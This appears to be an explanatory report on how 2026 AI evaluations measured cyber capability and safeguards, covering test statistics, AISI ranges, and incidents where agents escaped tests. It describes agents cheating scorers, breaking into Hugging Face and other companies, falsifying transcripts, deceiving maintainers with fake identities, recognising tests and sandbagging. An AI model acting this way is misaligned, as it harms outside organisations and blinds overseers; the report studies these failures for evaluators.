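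Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the share each version would finish if AISI ran it endlessly, so a rise from 3 finishes to 6 does not establish that the model became twice as good. A 95% confidence interval shows how rough the estimate is. Statisticians construct these intervals so that, over many experiments, at least 95% of them contain the true rate. For 3 finishes in 10, the exact method gives an interval from about 7% to 65%. The lower limit is the success rate at which three or more finishes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. For 6 finishes in 10, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

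The two intervals overlap heavily, but that doesn't settle whether the versions differ. Fisher's exact test addresses that question directly. The 9 finishes could be distributed among the 20 attempts in 167,960 ways, all equally likely if both versions were equally good. In 62,120 of them, one version gets three finishes or fewer. A split at least this uneven would therefore happen by luck about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they claim a difference, so these results fall far short of that standard.

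If AISI had run each version 30 times and seen the same proportions, 9 finishes against 18, p would have been about 0.04. Extra runs need not be expensive. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's estimate that one full-length range attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, thirty attempts would cost roughly $2,500 in model fees, though Mythos Preview may cost more and staff would still have to check what the model did.

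A smaller example shows how unstable these counts are. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same range in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's May post reports 3 of 10, so one additional finish raised the apparent success rate by half.

### Better evidence that models were improving

The newer Mythos Preview was probably better, and AISI had other evidence for this. The newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. That range includes industrial control systems, and no model had completed it before.

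AISI also has a suite of shorter tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would take. From a model's success rates, it calculates a time horizon, the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

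This evidence is stronger than the comparison of 3 finishes against 6, because it draws on many tasks and several models. When AISI removed any single model from the February calculation, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The evidence is weaker at the top of the scale, where only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite could no longer measure how much further its ability went.

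Small gaps in a ranking are less reliable than a trend like this. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch, but AISI reported 73% for Mythos Preview in an April post. The tasks may have changed between the two reports, and probably neither report shows which model is better at hacking.

### One success and many failures

A single genuine finish is enough to show that a model can do a task. In April 2026, three finishes in ten attempts showed for the first time that a model could carry out a 32-step attack alone, but left the success rate very uncertain.

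A success shows a capability only if the model actually solved the task. AISI reported in July that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it. A model that exploits the test environment can appear to have solved a task when it hasn't, so someone has to read the record of the run. The conclusion also has to match what the model did. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

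Attackers don't need a high success rate if they can try again. At 30% per attempt, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval, ten attempts give about an even chance. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone. Models faced no penalty for setting off alarms on AISI's range, but someone attacking a real company might.

A failure is much harder to interpret than a success. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it too little computing time, clumsy tools or a poor prompt. It might also perform below its ability because it detects that it is being tested. Testers generally need strong elicitation to rule out even some of these explanations.

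Mythos Preview failed AISI's first test on the Cooling Tower range. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so, as AISI noted at the time, the failure showed very little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A month later, the newer checkpoint completed the range three times.

An even clearer case comes from the suite of shorter tasks, where AISI normally stops models after 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare them over time. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt but failed at least one attempt at the other. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved that task on every attempt too.

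Human testers can underestimate a danger in the same way. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's engineers at first thought that no attacker could use the two flaws they had found in ChatGPT Agent. They kept working until they found a way to exploit them, but a less persistent team would have reported the flaws as harmless.

Before treating a model's failure as meaningful, a tester should at least raise the computing budget until further increases stop helping. Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so AISI had not reached that point. Tuning the tools to the model and having a second team try also help. AISI has published a protocol for elicitation experiments and a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber abilities, so the institute thinks such an argument is possible, though it takes far more work than listing failed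 runs.

### The rule of three

Even if the elicitation is excellent and the model never does the dangerous thing in the test, the tester can't conclude that it never will.

If a model misbehaves in one run with probability p, the chance that it behaves in all n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent runs without a failure is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The two-sided method used for the Mythos Preview intervals would put the bound nearer 3.7/n.

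With 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 runs without failing (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). A 1% failure rate may be fine for a tool that a few researchers use, but a popular product might handle a million requests a day, and at that rate 10,000 of them would fail.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 1 million uses |
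|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

(The first row uses the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for ten runs.)

To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a tester would need about three million runs without a failure. At $85 each, those runs would cost around $255 million for one version of one model. Short question-and-answer tests cost far less, but an agent has the most opportunity to do damage in the longest and most expensive tasks.

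The table is too optimistic because the rule assumes that runs are independent and resemble later use. If a tester ran ten scenarios 30 times each and saw no failures, they would learn a lot about those ten scenarios but very little about an eleventh. Malicious users also search for a request that works instead of picking requests at random. If a system fails once in a million tries on average but every time with a particular wording, they will copy that wording.

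### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested how the model behaved when nobody had asked it to attack outsiders. It published the results on 28 September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes agents taking part in a security exercise inside a simulation. Some went beyond the exercise and carried out a supply chain attack, tampering with software that other people would later install. They invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

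GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. For the test, AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs that monitor the model and block dangerous activity.

The 29% figure applies only to the configuration tested, which includes the model, its instructions, tools and safeguards, and the situation it was in. It is not a general rate at which Astra attacks software projects. OpenAI's customers use a different configuration, with the classifiers on. AISI also disabled classifiers for its live-internet runs in July, which led to a serious incident, and it stressed afterwards that the public could not buy the models in that form.

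Two other details of the September test probably affected the rate. Astra completed attacks only occasionally when AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra also often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that a human probably hadn't written the reply. The result might have been different if a supervisor had refused permission.

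No one can estimate the rate in real use simply by subtracting from 29.2%. The classifiers would presumably lower the rate, but the model may have detected signs of a simulation, a possibility AISI named as the main limitation of its results. Such signs might lead a model to attack more freely because the targets seem fake, or to behave better because someone seems to be watching.

Comparing models under identical conditions avoids some of these problems. Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's in the same simulation. The reliability of that comparison depends on the number of runs, which Help Net Security doesn't give. A rate of 29.2% could come from 7 of 24 runs or from 70 of 240. The 95% interval would be nearly 40 percentage points wide in the first case and about 12 in the second. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is also uncertain, because a model with 50 clean runs could still have a true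 rate of 6%, about the same as the rate AISI saw for Sol.

Even the ranking of the models can change with the setting. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests in realistic browsing and office environments, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions or get around controls. AISI found Astra worse than Sol, but both results could be right. A company that wants an agent to handle invoices should probably give more weight to OpenAI's tests, while one that wants an agent to look for security holes should worry about AISI's.

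Customers can't buy the configuration AISI tested, but it still matters because it is closer to what someone who stole the model would have, and to how developers sometimes run their own models internally.

### Artificial networks and real ones

The Last Ones had no active defenders and few defensive tools, so AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review the range's security design. Zero Energy imitates a research company with much stronger protections, and AISI didn't plant a route for the attacker to find.

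The range took five months to build. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first attempt. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer."

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. These samples are about as small as those for Mythos Preview, but a dozen runs can reveal a very large difference between models, though they will usually miss a moderate one. The exact intervals for the success rates start at 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72%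 for GPT-6 Astra. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, the chance of such a complete split between it and GPT-6.2 Astra would be 1 in 455 if the two were equally good.

It is less clear what the result means for a real company, because several things made the range easier than it should have been. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists disabled safeguards, no security staff to respond to alarms and an important Windows protection that AISI had turned off for technical reasons. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they didn't have to break in from outside first. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

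Other differences made the range harder to attack than a real company's network. Real companies have staff whom an attacker can trick, and often old systems that nobody maintains. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

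AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reported in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This fairly describes the models' ability on that range, since better tools, more money or human help could only improve it. But the findings don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, because a good security team might push that rate well below anything AISI measured.

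Another company's tests of the same model show how much results depend on the target. Irregular, a security company, tests models on real software and hardware without planted flaws. In its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the hardest. Someone who had read only that report might have expected Astra to struggle with AISI's hardened network.

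Results also go out of date. Mythos Preview changed between AISI's April and May reports without a new model name, and AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can noticeably change estimates of what the best AI can do. A certificate for "Claude Mythos Preview" would have covered both versions, although AISI had tested only the first. Defences change too, and the software on Zero Energy lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so a company that installs updates promptly may be a harder target than AISI's range.

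### Testing the safeguards

To learn what a malicious customer could do with a model, somebody has to attack its safeguards.

If a tester gets past a safeguard once, the safeguard has a weakness, but a week of failed attempts does not rule out one that a cleverer attacker would find. The most useful result is therefore how long it took skilled people to break in.

AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, summarised in Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, gives the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats a model's refusals across many harmful requests. That time rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, but AISI still found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

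This is real progress, and it will deter casual attackers. It will do less to stop a criminal group, which can spare several hours, and once somebody publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work. The figure also depends on how good attack methods are. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the time an attacker needs could fall again even if the safeguards stay the same.

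Some safeguards are part of the model itself. AISI tested protein-design models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and did little damage to other abilities, but further training could undo it. This is a serious weakness in open-weight models, because anyone can download them and the developer can't stop users from training them further.

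The Astra report would have been more useful alongside a test of this kind. According to AISI, OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block the attacks that Astra carried out, but that doesn't show how often they would have worked. If AISI had repeated the simulation with the classifiers on, a fall from 29% to 1% would have been good news for customers, and a fall to 20% would have been a reason to delay the release.

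### Decisions that need only a lower limit

Despite these limits, capability tests can inform many decisions, because officials, companies and customers routinely act under uncertainty. A hospital's IT manager who learns that a model can take over a weakly defended network has a reason to fix the hospital's network now, whether the model's true success rate is 7% or 65%.

In response to the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to regard any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, Engadget reports. It also told them to deal with security flaws within hours and to take systems offline if they could not maintain them. None of these measures were new, Haigh admitted, but the test gave organisations a better reason to stop putting them off.

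A developer does not need a confidence interval to repair a flaw that a tester has found, as OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent shows. In its account of working with the American and British institutes, OpenAI also describes joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse, and says the collaboration made widely used products safer. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of its own improvement, and a repaired safeguard is a new configuration that somebody should test again. Even so, an attacker who relied on those flaws has to find others.

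The decision to release a model is harder because it requires an upper limit on the harm, and no practical number of runs can establish one for rare failures. A test can still inform the decision. AISI's comparison of Astra with Sol gave OpenAI a reason to contain the new model more tightly than the old one. AISI suggested that, besides using the standard safeguards, developers may need to confine such models to sealed environments and monitor them, but warned that both measures could become less reliable as models improve. AISI could not require either measure, so the decision remained with OpenAI.

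## Evaluations in 2026 that models gamed or escaped

A capability test normally assumes that the model tries to solve the task it was given. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that METR ended up with three scores, the highest more than twenty times the lowest.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is like AISI's 80% horizon but with a success rate of one half. It refers to the time a human would need for a task, not to how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR sets a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and records how consistently the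 model finishes each one. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success, p, falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as t increases, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is one half.

METR calls it cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same standard software.

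In a hypothetical example, a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 30%, which suggests a horizon below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, which suggests a horizon above 16 hours. If the tester excludes the cheating attempts, the rate is 50%. Sol's results also varied with how cheating was counted.

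| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The estimate is so imprecise because METR had no data for several informative long tasks after it discarded the attempts that involved cheating.

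None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates Sol's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempt would be fair if Sol cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve honestly, which seems unlikely.

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and the scores OpenAI supplied for other benchmarks suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion is probably correct, but METR, an independent evaluator, had to rely on the developer's numbers when its own measurement failed.

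OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. It also warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Models that recognise a test

Earlier models had cheated in similar ways to Sol. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes how METR catalogued cheating in its tests by monitoring models' chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. METR concluded that the models knew their users would not want them to cheat and did it anyway.

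Evaluation awareness is harder to detect than cheating, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test looks the same during the test as one that always behaves well.

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate. But suppose the model recognised 270 of those trials as tests and would have behaved well in them whatever it does elsewhere. Only the other 30 trials are evidence about its behaviour in use, and they give an upper bound of about 10%. The tester usually doesn't know which 30 they are. If the model recognised every trial as a test, no number of failure-free trials would give an upper bound on its failure rate outside tests.

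METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment, but gave no rate. OpenAI has also measured how much a model's behaviour can change between a test and ordinary use, a related effect. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during a hacking test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI changed the setup rather than the model's awareness of being tested, and the model looked worse in the test than it would in use. But if behaviour can change that much between settings, a change in the other direction could make a dangerous model look safe.

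Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, causes the same problem for capability tests. A model might score badly on purpose because it has inferred that a high score would lead to tighter restrictions. The tester would then record a dangerous ability as missing, and a larger computing budget would not help, because the model would not use it to succeed. METR did not report that Sol did this. But some agents in OpenAI's July tests knowingly risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help other agents cheat. Anyone who read only their scores would have underestimated these agents, even though they were not trying to look weak.

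METR found Sol's overt misconduct somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious misalignment. METR would worry more about a successor that showed far fewer faults, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. According to METR, a traditional pre-release test cannot distinguish a model that has improved from one that has learned to hide its faults, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

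### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran the tests on its own infrastructure, without an outside tester and with reduced safeguards. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

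Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck found a way to exchange messages and then to reach the internet. On 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. From 13 July they turned to OpenAI's network, where they eventually gained full control of a research cluster.

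Most of the agents had already obtained their flags by cheating, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They searched Hugging Face partly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

OpenAI was responsible for the setup, and by its own account it missed several chances to prevent the breach. In late May, one of its teams noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. Their repairs happened to wipe the agents' message board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI also did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted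 the security team more than a day before the breach.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an OpenAI alert flagged suspicious activity and five days before OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were involved.

### What METR and Redwood Research could check

Unlike a test, an investigation starts from something the model has already done. Investigators can establish what happened and challenge the developer's account, but they cannot estimate how often such behaviour would occur.

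OpenAI agreed to an investigation of this kind by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The three published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

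The investigators examined about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chains of thought, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which could have skewed the picture. On the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts, and estimated from the results that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. This check makes their findings much stronger, because they did not have to take OpenAI's word that the records were nearly complete.

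They concluded that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected the attack to help the group cheat and because they tended to help their peers.

The investigators also found that agents had tampered with the evidence. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The falsifications they found were small, obvious trials, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones designed to be harder to find.

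Another weakness was that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, because individual transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol. The investigators caught their assistants making mistakes and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents in the transcripts. They did not catch the assistants lying, but were not confident that they would have. Reviewing a sample with a model from another developer would have given some protection against this, though not against errors that all such models share.

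The terms of access left other gaps. The investigators could not query the internal model behind most of the attack or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure. The agreement excluded the later attack on OpenAI's network, OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page one. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, so their work is not an endorsement of it.

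OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators marked where OpenAI had removed a passage about the internal model's training, and stated that, except where noted, no redaction hid anything important to their conclusions. Readers still have to trust them on this, but they know much more than they would if the report had been edited without disclosure.

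A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, but it provides almost no evidence on whether OpenAI has made a repeat unlikely, which an accident investigator would normally have examined.

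### One testing firm and four developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations, in some cases as early as April. All six involved test environments run by Irregular, the security company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra.

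Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company had checked every route to the internet or monitored the runs as they happened.

Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as a fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. It eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. An internal research model broke into one company's application, worked out that the target was not part of the exercise, and stopped.

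Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it. The model had correctly reasoned that this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The usual concern about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave well because it detects a test, but Mythos 5 did harm because it wrongly believed it was in one. A model could make the same mistake while working for a customer.

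Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description is reasonable for the research model's run but less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic also notes that its newest model behaved best, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Other developers soon reported similar cases. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website during an Irregular test. The next day, Meta disclosed that its model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. The model was Muse Spark 1.1, according to a report in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta would not give NPR (2026) further details.

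Google's case became public on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that a Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May during a test by Irregular, which told Google in late July. Google said the model stopped each time it recognised a real company.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that its engineers failed to notice that a fictional company name matched a real domain, and that the company unintentionally left internet access available. The post traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different one. Irregular may have meant only the first, but its post does not resolve the discrepancy or give a total number of incidents. Security experts quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism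 over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* complained that the post left key questions unanswered.

The episode also shows a risk of relying on a few specialist testers. A firm that works for many developers builds up expertise and can compare their models, but one mistake in its setup can affect all of those developers. A developer that used Irregular to check its own testing had no protection against a flaw in Irregular's environment.

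### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In a serious incident between 25 and 28 July, AI agents in a hacking test run by AISI, a government tester, acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says this was not an escape, because the institute had given the agents internet access so that they could work as a human attacker would.

AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's boundaries. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they should not count as separate incidents.

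That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented identities to pressure one of the project's volunteers, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance.

AISI was responsible for the setup. It had named the networks the agents could attack but had not told the agents how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it seem that the agents could complete the task only by going out of bounds. AISI was not monitoring the agents as they worked, and it learned of the problem when its general security system flagged unusual data leaving the network. It then contained the incident within about an hour.

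AISI and Anthropic have both said they plan to have METR review their incidents. An outside review is especially valuable in AISI's case because the institute was investigating its own mistake.

### Whether admitting a failure should raise trust

When a company reports a breach, that should lower trust in its tests, because its containment failed. It should also raise trust in what the company says about those tests, because the company looked for failures and was willing to publish one.

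Models had been breaking into real systems since April 2026, but nobody had reported it, so the lack of reports that spring was a poor reason for trust. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Several of these cases would probably have stayed hidden without the breach at Hugging Face and OpenAI's admission.

Anthropic's disclosure is more useful than most because it includes the number of runs it checked. It reported six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI gave the same kind of counts for its much smaller test. Anthropic did its own counting, but an outside reviewer can check the count. Meta's statement includes no comparable figures.

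Google's disclosure deserves less credit because it came only after a journalist's questions. Google had told the affected companies and federal authorities, and argued that it did not need to tell the public because the model did no damage and stopped. It compared the event to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems. The comparison is weak because the three affected companies had not invited anyone.

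If customers and politicians punish companies each time they admit a failure, the companies that search hardest for failures will look the most dangerous, and their competitors will learn not to search. Requiring every developer to disclose failures would remove most of that disadvantage. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester called for such a rule in her letter about the Meta incident, along with federal testing standards and containment requirements (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

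### Safety rules for testers

These tests endangered people who had never agreed to take part. Most of the safety rules proposed since then come from the organisations that ran or commissioned the tests.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions in real time. It is also adding checks that a test's intended solution works. Anthropic wants test environments to meet the same security standards as any other system its models run in. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, approves internet access or reduced safeguards, and handles credentials. It also said it would review how it decides when a tester must stop a run and whom the tester must notify.

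Clear instructions are the easiest of these measures to adopt. In AISI's September test of GPT-6 Astra, explicit limits made attacks much rarer. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face continued after identifying their actions as out of bounds, so instructions cannot replace a secure environment.

Hacking tests are hard to monitor because nearly everything the model does looks suspicious, and ordinary security software flags the permitted attacks too. Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

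Cutting off internet access would prevent many accidents, and Irregular has done this for now, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). But the firm argues that some tests need controlled access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it could underestimate the danger. AISI's plan to allow only selected connections seems a better long-term answer, provided someone checks those connections before every run.

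Such checks take time, but Irregular typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Developers that want safer testing will have to give testers longer, even if this delays a release.

After the Hugging Face incident, METR urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR has an interest in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for that work, but the August report shows why the proposal is a good one.

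In August, The Record described legal liability for tests that harm outsiders as an open question. If developers and testers had to pay for the damage, they would have a financial reason to spend an extra day checking the setup.

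## Evaluators inside the companies: METR, Anthropic and OpenAI

Two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR published a study of whether AI agents could get out of control inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed whole companies because testing a public model can't show outsiders what work developers give their unreleased models or how closely developers monitor those models.

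### One assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a five-step pilot that covered 16 February to 16 March.

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.
2. Each company supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the technology was progressing.
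3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made small corrections and additions in response to their comments, but it did not ask for their approval.

METR also drew on its own tests of public models, on documents the companies had already published, and on an exercise in which testers attacked Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. An Anthropic employee had proposed that exercise separately.

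METR examined whether a company's own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Using a framework from criminal investigation, it assessed the agents' means (what harmful things they could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt would get past the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means for one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it.

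METR expected such deployments to become much harder to stop within months. In the Hugging Face breach, agents coordinated an unauthorised attack, which is roughly what METR was worried about, though the breach doesn't prove the forecast right.

An assessment of a company probably also stays current longer than a test of one model, because a developer changes its monitoring and working habits less often than its models. METR designed the exercise so that evaluators could repeat it at intervals, whether or not a new model was due.

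### What the four companies could hold back

The companies could not veto the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts. But METR's report on its test of GPT-5.6 Sol a month later still needed OpenAI's approval.

METR is unusually frank about the pilot's other weaknesses. Any company could leave for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell the public, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and left. Suppose ten companies join such a pilot, four of them have serious problems, and two of those four leave after reading their private reports. The published report would then show serious problems at 25% of the eight remaining companies, although the true share among the original ten was 40%.

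Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only when it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without mention.

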